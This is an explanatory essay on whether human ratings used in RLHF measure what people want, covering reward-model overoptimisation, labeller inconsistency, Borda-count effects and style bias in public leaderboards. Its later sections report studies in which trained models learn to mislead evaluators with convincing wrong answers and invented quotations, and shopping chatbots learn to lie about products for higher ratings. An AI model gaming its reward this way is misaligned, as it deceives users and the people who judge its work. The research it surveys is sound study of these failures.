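Part of the explanation is random error. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, and both follow normal curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average can then be expected to be only 2 points better than average, because high-scoring answers tend to be ones whose error raised their score. Gao and colleagues point out that this sort of error makes the reward model overestimate the quality of high-scoring answers, but can't by itself make quality fall. In this example, a higher score always means a better answer on average.

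For quality to fall, some bad answers must get very high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that people hate but that makes the reward model score the answer far above those without it. This would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary pairs, because only about 0.2% of pairs would contain such an answer. But if the chatbot writes 1,000 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, in which case the reward model picks an answer people hate. With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

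A reward model that is valid for ordinary answers can therefore be invalid for the answers that training selects. The accuracy figures above, such as 72.4%, are for ordinary answers.

### Scores, choices and beliefs about the model

The form of the question also affects what labellers report. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that scores and pairwise choices can disagree. A labeller might give two answers a 6 each, then firmly choose one when she sees them side by side. Or she might choose an answer she had scored lower than the other, if comparing them makes her notice a mistake she had missed.

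Both OpenAI projects trained on comparisons and used scores for some of their evaluations. Comparisons aren't affected by how lenient a labeller is, but only scores let a labeller record that both answers are bad. If the two methods favour different answers, a developer needs a reason to trust one over the other, and the more convenient method may not be closer to what users would want.

Labellers' ratings may also depend on how capable they believe the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Two labellers may both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, but one who expects it to drive perfectly should choose the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes should choose the longer road.

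Dandekar and colleagues found in an experiment that changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities changed the participants' preferences by a statistically significant amount. The researchers argue that labellers should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, because a car that learns to prefer a cliff road but steers imperfectly may drive off it. They also prove, in a simplified case, that if a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent does worse by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times the original mistake.

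Something similar could happen with chatbots, although the theory is about agents that take a series of actions. A labeller who trusts a chatbot's arithmetic may prefer an answer that works out a dose of medicine, while one who doesn't may prefer an answer that refers the user to a pharmacist. The reward model is trained only on their choices, so it will represent their different beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy as different preferences.

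### What one reward model learned

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model before and after training on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons, which were meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward, much as Seresinhe and colleagues did with photographs.

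Training mostly had the intended effect. Before training, harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than comparable harmful ones, and afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence, which the dataset wasn't meant to teach, still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40.

Even after training on these pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of them. Labellers in OpenAI's projects disagreed with each other about as often, and some of the human choices may have been mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched their choices both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted them both times.

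Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noisy data. The two AI models could also share a bias, such as favouring polished writing, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that people were wrong. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made mismatches more likely, so the reward model was at least partly responding to style. Researchers would have to ask people again to find out whether the labellers or the models were right about the disputed pairs.

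### Labellers beside other sources of reward

Developers now get rewards from AI judges and written rubrics as well as from labellers. A rubric lists what a good answer to a request should include. For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

Labeller ratings remain important, though it is hard to say how important. In 2025, Dandekar and colleagues still described RLHF as one of the main tools for aligning powerful AI systems. Revel and colleagues report that people downloaded Anthropic's comparisons about 108,000 times a month as of August 2024, down from 330,000 the month before. They also report that researchers have developed ways to generate artificial data to make up for shortages. Downloads are weak evidence of how much large developers use ratings, because these developers can collect their own privately.

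The alternatives replace labellers to different degrees. A program can test code without anyone rating it, although somebody has to decide what to test. With a rubric, people write down in advance what makes an answer good, instead of choosing between answers. An AI judge may have been trained on human ratings, so it can repeat their faults, though each judgment costs much less. For requests with no answer key, such as the goldfish poem, a developer still has to find out, directly or indirectly, what people like.

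## Labellers who scored the same reply differently

OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but even a single labeller may rate inconsistently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and argues that labellers' responses often may not reflect preferences at all.

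### PRISM and PluriHarms

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models replied to each opening message. Participants scored every reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn for the participant to score.

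In one way, PRISM is better suited to measuring preferences than the InstructGPT ratings, because participants scored replies to their own questions. Kirk and colleagues also gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so participants applied their own standards.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Participants imagined that the chatbot answered each request helpfully and accurately, and judged how harmful that would be. They saw no actual replies. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. A language model had written sets of requests, each on one topic and ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and Li and colleagues mostly chose requests from the middle of that range.

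A harm score is not quite a preference, since someone might think that an answer about picking locks could do some harm and still want the chatbot to give it. But developers use harm scores to decide what a chatbot should refuse, so it matters whether the scores are stable.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers had already found the same problem. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, had a correlation near zero. He called such answers non-attitudes, because these people apparently had no opinion to report. Later work suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change a great deal when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Even well-informed people give non-attitudes on questions they have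 never considered. Labellers have a further reason to answer, since it is their job.

Other people have reasons for their answers, but the reasons change with the question. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that preferences between gambles could reverse. Someone might choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a long shot at a big prize, but then put a higher price on the long shot. These reversals tend to go in the same direction, so they aren't random. One explanation is that people give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price.

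Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. The political scientist John Zaller had proposed in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A labeller who values both honesty and tact may think of honesty the first time she reads a blunt reply and of tact the second, and so score it differently even though her values haven't changed.

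Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, because they contain no information about what anyone wants. A constructed preference does contain some, and a better question might bring out more.

A third problem is that labellers may understand the question differently. Measurement invariance is the condition that a question means the same thing to every group that answers it. A question about whether a reply is helpful may not meet this condition, since labellers can take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. If they disagree about an answer to the man with the headache, they may all want the same things for him and differ only about what "helpful" means. Asking them again won't reveal this, since each labeller can give the same answer every time. Researchers can instead interview labellers about what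 they took the question to mean, or check whether people from different groups who agree on most items still answer this one differently.

### What the repeated scores in PRISM show

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs in which one participant had scored replies to the same or nearly the same message. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%.

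This rate doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves, because the two replies were also the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In nearly all the others, the message was the same but the replies differed, so the participant may just have liked one reply more. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the 44 pairs in which the same model had written both replies, and sorted them by reading them.

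| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact (the rater misread or misunderstood) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

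One person's scores for the same friendly greeting spanned almost the whole scale. The 57% applies only to inconsistent repeats, not to ratings in general, because all 44 cases were in the sample for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. If exact repeats were inconsistent as often as the 683 pairs, the cases counted in the 57% would make up about 11% of all exact repeats.

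Exact repeats are also an unrepresentative sample of conversation. Two people rarely have the same exchange word for word, and one person rarely has it twice, unless it is something like "Hello" or "Thank you". Of the 44 cases, 18 were pleasantries like these, eight were factual questions, and only four involved ethics or politics. Noise in ratings of greetings is unlikely to do a chatbot much harm. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings out of preference data.

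They classified every pleasantry as a non-attitude and no case involving values as one, and they take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. The evidence would be stronger if they had classified the cases without looking at the content. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about that kind of exchange, so the pattern partly follows from the method.

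### Which other replies were on the screen

When the models were working properly, PRISM participants scored each reply beside one to three others, and the scores determined which model they would talk to next. A participant might therefore give a plain greeting 100 when the other replies are worse and 10 when they are livelier. Her ranking of the greetings could stay the same while the standard she scored them by changed with the set, much as people might give a pine forest a lower score when the set includes the Grand Canyon.

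Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers partly so that scores in one conversation would not depend on scores in another. They accept that a slider still adds some noise to each person's ratings, because it takes more thought than choosing a reply. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the message, the reply and the model, but not the other replies on the screen. We therefore can't tell from their 44 cases whether a labeller's opinion was unstable or the score changed because the labeller was comparing the reply with different ones.

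Some of the repeats may have been on the same screen. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two replies from one model, which can be identical. One published case is a reply to a thank-you that mentions tips on investing, and a model is unlikely to have written the same sentence in two separate conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues say the repeats happened on different occasions, but none of the filters they list is based on time.

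A score of exactly 50 also appears in four of the nine published PRISM cases. If the slider started in the middle, a participant who saw two identical replies may have scored one and left the other at 50. The difference between her scores would then be due to a fault in the interface, and we couldn't use it to judge whether she had a preference.

### From 19.9% to 56.4%

An appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with the median labeller inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs. But the 683 pairs came from about 388 people, and only 103 of them had any inconsistent pair, so the median rate among those 388 people is zero. A median can differ from an overall rate when some people contribute more pairs than others, but that can't explain this gap.

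The 56.4% seems to come from a larger pool in the same appendix, which has 43,933 pairs from 1,396 people. In that pool, 54.9% of the pairs were inconsistent, and all but eight people had at least one inconsistent pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how the larger pool differs from the smaller one, but its size suggests that it may consist mostly of pairs of replies to the same opening message. PRISM contains 68,371 scored replies in 8,011 conversations. Later turns have at most two replies each, so the opening turns must contain at least 30,049, or nearly four per conversation. These form at least 42,000 pairs. If such pairs do make up most of the pool, the 54.9% mainly measures how often people thought one model had answered better than another. Kirk and colleagues showed people several models' replies so that they could express such preferences.

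### Two wordings of one request

No labeller in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each labeller's scores for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of such requests, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

Here too, many of the differences were sensible. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven pairs to be really equivalent. In one of the other pairs, the first request asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51 respectively. A labeller who scored the second 20 points higher counts towards the 35.7%, although Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it is more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, at least 106 of the 240 differences were in the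 direction they expected.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Across these, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points.

| What both requests ask about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Labellers more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
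| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One labeller gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, in which the wording decided the score. But the group's average score was also about 15 points lower for the second request. The first request mentions ignoring alarms. The second mentions maximising power output, so some people may have read it as an engineering problem. PluriHarms can include two requests from the same set, written to differ in harm, so these two may not have been equivalent. The averages can't show whether they were, because an effect of wording would shift them too.

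The app requests have nearly identical average scores, so labellers didn't generally think one was worse. But more than a fifth of labellers scored them over 30 points apart, and their differences cancelled out in the average, as the hikers' did. This looks more like instability, but the wording may not have caused it. If each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 17 points, roughly 22% of labellers would score two identically worded requests more than 30 points apart. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need some labellers to score the same request twice, with the wording unchanged.

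Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey of their own, in which 15 people scored two pairs of equivalent requests, including the pair about the app. Two of the 15 (about 13%) scored equivalent requests at least 15 points apart.

### Strict labellers can look consistent

The most practical claim in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that inconsistent labellers change what a developer would treat as harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and gave each labeller an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

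inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means a labeller's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly picked requests. Labellers with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labellers are systematically more permissive.

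However, the ratio measures how much a labeller's scores vary across different requests on one theme, not across repeated ratings of the same request. Li and colleagues deliberately collected requests with different levels of harm, so a labeller who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will have a higher ratio than one who condemns them all. Daniel and Boster similarly complained that dividing by an observer's overall spread penalises people who see large differences.

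Dividing by a labeller's own variance only partly prevents her from looking consistent just because she scores nearly everything 100. If her few low scores are scattered at random, her ratio will average about 1, like anyone else's. (If she scores everything 100, the ratio is zero divided by zero.) But her low scores are probably for harmless requests, some of which may not belong to any harm theme. Those scores would raise the variance of her random sets without affecting the variance within any theme.

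Suppose 120 of the 150 requests belong to a theme and the other 30, which are harmless, don't. Two invented labellers apply simple rules, and neither would change any score if asked again.

| Labeller | Requests with a theme | Requests without a theme | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 for all of them | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Permissive | 100 for the worst quarter of each theme, 0 for the rest | 0 | 20 | 1.17 |

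A random set of either labeller's scores has an average variance of 1,600. Within a theme, the variance is 0 for the strict labeller and 1,875 for the permissive one. The permissive labeller therefore looks inconsistent only because she objects to fewer things. An effect like this could produce at least part of the −0.65 correlation.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent labellers flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five labellers and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of labellers, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of the 150 requests is 11.3%, not 18.6%. The 18.6% would fit if they had added the two counts together, or if they had left out requests without a theme.

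Either way, some verdicts would flip even if every labeller were perfectly stable, because keeping the half with lower ratios raises the average score by about 7 points. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so a small rise can push many of them past 50. A developer who filtered labellers this way would be removing the more permissive people, though she might think she was removing noise.

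Other results suggest that labellers' scores do reflect stable views. Most labellers' average ratios were below 1, so their scores were more orderly than random ones. Li and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict a labeller's scores for 50 requests. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 25.4 points when given the group's average scores for the other 100 requests, and by 19.6 when given that labeller's own scores instead. The labeller's own scores would not have helped if they had been random. Some of the improvement may only reflect a habit of scoring high or low, but that habit is still a stable standard.

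### Rival explanations

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their work. The most obvious is that labellers weren't paying attention. They reply that PluriHarms labellers who failed attention checks had already been excluded, and that those who remained gave sensible scores to clear cases. The Goldman Sachs requests give this reply some support. Someone clicking at random would have scored them far apart as often as any other pair, but only 5% of labellers did. Still, a labeller can quickly understand a question about somebody's degree and misread one about boron levels. The median participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 survey questions and rate 150 requests, which leaves at most about 25 seconds per request.

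Another objection is that errors cancel when developers pool many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that errors caused by wording or task design are systematic, so pooling preserves them. Pooling does preserve any error most labellers share, which would include the lower scores for the second reactor request if the wording caused them. Their answer applies less to the app requests, where the average scores barely changed.

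RLHF has also produced very useful chatbots, as the InstructGPT results showed, which would be strange if the ratings were mostly noise. To explain this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the faults in the ratings may be harmless in ordinary use, that models may learn the right patterns despite them, or that evaluations may contain the same faults and so fail to show the damage. They don't claim to know which explanation is right.

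They also admit that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting labellers by consistency produces a better reward model. They mainly argue that developers should find out, and that a basic check is cheap. In their example, a developer who pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings would pay another $250 to have labellers repeat 5% of the items. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings so that she doesn't answer from memory.

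### Pooling labellers who apply different standards

Labellers can all pass these checks and still apply different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns from such a group. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or what she takes "helpful" to mean.

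Suppose a chatbot can answer the man with the headache in three ways. It can explain the possible causes thoroughly but coldly, comfort him without telling him much, or do both nearly as well. Sixty percent of the labellers take "helpful" to mean informative, and the other 40% take it to mean supportive. The table shows each reply's score by each standard, from 0 to 10.

| Reply | "Informative" labellers (60%) | "Supportive" labellers (40%) | Average value | Chance of beating another reply | Fitted reward |
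|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but cold | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Comforting but vague | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% | −0.27 |

All the labellers think the reply that does both is nearly perfect, and it has by far the highest average. But 60% of them choose the thorough reply over it, and a pairwise comparison doesn't record how slight their preference is. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the thorough reply the highest reward. A chatbot trained on this reward will learn to give an answer that 40% of labellers consider worthless.

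Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, not by their average value to people. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each reply by its chance of beating another reply picked at random. Each person's opinion of a reply counts only as the share of other replies she thinks it beats.

This gives too little weight to people who care a great deal. If the values someone places on replies follow a normal curve, a reply two standard deviations above her average beats about 98% of the others. One that is four standard deviations above beats almost 100%, so doubling its advantage adds only about two percentage points. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, the reward gives too little weight to a minority of students who have low incomes and care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, which are federal grants for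 students who need financial help.

Collecting scores instead of choices would record how much people care, but it would bring back the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's. The average of 9.0 in the table is valid only if a 9 from an "informative" labeller means the same as a 9 from a "supportive" one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's scores are less comparable between people than rankings would be.

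Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single number. The thorough reply would then have a wide range, and the developer could see that something hidden was dividing the labellers. Real users seem to be divided too. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top score in an opening turn.

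The developer could not tell from a wide range of scores *why* the labellers disagree. She could repeat the questions to find labellers who had no view and answered at random. Those who understand "helpful" differently would give the same answers again, so she would also have to ask them what they think the word means. If they agree once she has explained it, she can fix the instructions, but if some users really want comfort and others want information, the chatbot will have to treat them differently.

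## Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Labellers who understand "helpful" differently can disagree about a reply without any of them making a mistake. When they judge only whether an answer is correct, they share one standard, and a researcher can compare their ratings with the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for models before and after training. People approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly any more likely to be correct. The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and critics have since found serious faults in the training.

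### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. The model chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that had tempted the most people, then wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a dataset of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

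Wen and colleagues used evaluators, meaning labellers whose judgments served only to test the models. The 35 hired for the questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. A trial round had removed careless people, including some who just agreed with the model. None of the evaluators knew whether a piece of work came from before or after training.

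For the questions, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model was fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs, so they simulated those judgments. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

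Wen and colleagues report that training barely increased correctness. For the model trained on Arena votes, correctness was about 52% before training and 50% after, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Correctness | Wrong work that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' mistakes overall |
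|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | Little change | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | About 52% to 50% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | Little change | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

We can calculate from these figures how many of the extra approvals went to wrong work. Approvals are correct work approved plus wrong work approved, and mistakes are correct work rejected plus wrong work approved. If the share of correct work stays the same, the rise in wrong work approved is half the sum of the rises in approvals and mistakes. For programs this is about 14.3 points, the whole increase in approval. For the model trained on Arena votes it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. In the first row it is 10.8 points, more than the total increase, so evaluators must also have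 approved fewer correct answers. They were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard. They used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the increase.

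Before training, the model sometimes began an argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and ended it by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. One wrong program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. Four tests picked at random from the dataset would have caught it more than 99% of the time. The evaluator's tests were therefore probably too easy, and the training had rewarded programs that pass easy tests.

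### Sincere, consistent and wrong

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had good reason to judge accurately. An evaluator who approved a wrong answer presumably wanted a correct one and believed she was looking at it. Her rating combined a preference with a belief, as did the ratings in Dandekar and colleagues' driving example. A reward model is trained only on the approval, so it learns to favour whatever makes evaluators believe an answer is correct.

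An evaluator who trusts any argument that includes a quotation can approve the same wrong answer every time, so asking her again wouldn't reveal the problem. If her colleagues trust quotations too, they will agree with her. She wouldn't press a "no preference" button, because she does have a preference. The ratings could therefore be perfectly reliable and still be invalid as a measure of which answers people would want if they knew the facts.

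The evaluators' main difficulty was probably lack of time. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 3,700 English words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. An evaluator with three minutes has to rely heavily on the argument. But the dataset's correct answers also come from human judgment, since three to five people answered each question without a time limit. So human judgment can be a good measure of correctness on these questions if people have time to read the passage.

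Some simple arithmetic shows why a model might become more convincing instead of more accurate. If c is the share of answers that are right, then

approval = c × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Training on approval rewards correctness only to the extent that evaluators can recognise it. Suppose half the answers are right, and evaluators approve 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so that overall approval is 55%. Increasing the share of right answers from 50% to 70% would raise approval by only 2 points, to 57%. If half the answers were still wrong but were convincing enough for evaluators to approve 70% of them, approval would rise by 10 points, to 65%.

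Evaluators also failed to notice real improvements. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models gave more correct answers, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. This training did not improve the arguments for the answers, and unconvincing arguments often left evaluators unsure, which the researchers counted as a rejection.

### Missing passages

Chandna and colleagues examined the study's code and found that the model usually couldn't have learned to answer the questions. The software cut off each passage after about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage. In the formula above, c could hardly change, so making arguments more convincing was almost the only way to raise the reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated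 the original training, their models chose the same letter for about 98% of answers.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With a reward model fitted to general human preferences, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, correctness stayed close to chance. This suggests the missing text explains most of the original model's failure to improve.

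The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for evaluators to read.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that some companies can't afford to train on long passages. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because real labellers don't have time to check long documents. This second point has some force, since a labeller who compares two answers about a headache can't check what happens to the headache either. But the evaluators in the study could at least search the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people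 it stood in for.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the evaluation with people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. That objection seems right. The experiment is good evidence that people will approve more wrong work when it becomes more convincing, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes wrong work more convincing.

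### Confident wording

People's ratings can be misled without any training. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of labellers score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

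That could mean that people don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them. The researchers' second experiment supports the second explanation. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, then compared labellers' error counts with their own careful checks of 300 answers for each kind of error. Labellers missed factual errors generally, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Labellers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the content as well as the tone, so the experiment didn't hold quality perfectly constant.

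Assertiveness correlated with overall scores at 0.68. This doesn't prove that people reward an assertive tone, because good answers may also sound more assertive. But that would not explain as easily why evaluators misjudged factual errors.

Labellers also let their overall impression affect their judgment of the facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different request, labellers marked it as factually wrong more often, even though they were instructed to judge facts independently of the request. Adding a question about accuracy may therefore not produce an independent measure of it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) replaced a single overall judgment with separate judgments of several qualities. This made AI judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdsourced evaluations.

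### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They can choose an answer for its layout as well as its content. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when the group adjusted for length and formatting.

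The adjustment adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB + s × d)))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and s measures how much that difference sways voters. A regression estimates s and the models' scores together from all the votes. According to Arena, as the site is now called, the first version of this method covered an answer's length and how many headers, bold passages and lists it had, each with its own d and s.

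Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of this gap, 0.16 remains, and we would expect A to win only 54% of votes with answers of equal length.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to adjust for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* announced that these adjustments would soon apply to every category of the leaderboard. Other leaderboards have adopted similar methods. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

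These adjustments are useful, but they don't measure how much voters *should* care about style. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. If longer answers usually have more useful content, the regression can attribute some of the content's value to length. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better. The adjustments don't correct for factual errors either, so a short, plain and wrong answer can still do well.

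Adjusting the leaderboard also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who fits an ordinary reward model to them can still train a chatbot to write long answers full of lists. It may not take much data to cause this sort of problem. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that biasing less than 1% of the data towards a format introduced a significant bias.

### Asking after the outcome

A developer could instead wait to collect ratings until people know how an answer turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. She then buys one of three products or nothing, and rates the chatbot either immediately or after finding out whether the product met her requirement.

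Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, and a suitable purchase has a value of 1, no purchase 0 and an unsuitable purchase −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions is suitable, and the customer is 90% sure it's telling the truth, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot is honest, she buys nothing and the value is 0. So if she rates the answer immediately, based on what she expects, she will rate the lie higher. Once she has the television, the lie's actual value is −1, which is lower than the 0 she would have got from an honest answer.

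Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots entirely on simulated feedback. A language model played the customer and rated the service, either immediately or after a simulation had revealed the outcome. The chatbot's claims could affect what the customer bought but not whether the product had the feature, so creating false expectations about the feature did not improve ratings given after the outcome. Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction, but the real benefit to them fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both.

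They then had 200 people use the chatbots, half with each version. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could keep or return the product. The benefit score follows the scale above, except that a suitable purchase scores less than 1 if a cheaper suitable product was available.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Average benefit | Regret rate |
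|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points, well within chance for groups of this size, even though one chatbot on average left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among that chatbot's users, immediate ratings didn't correlate significantly with benefit. This is a clear failure of predictive validity, which a developer who collected only immediate ratings wouldn't see.

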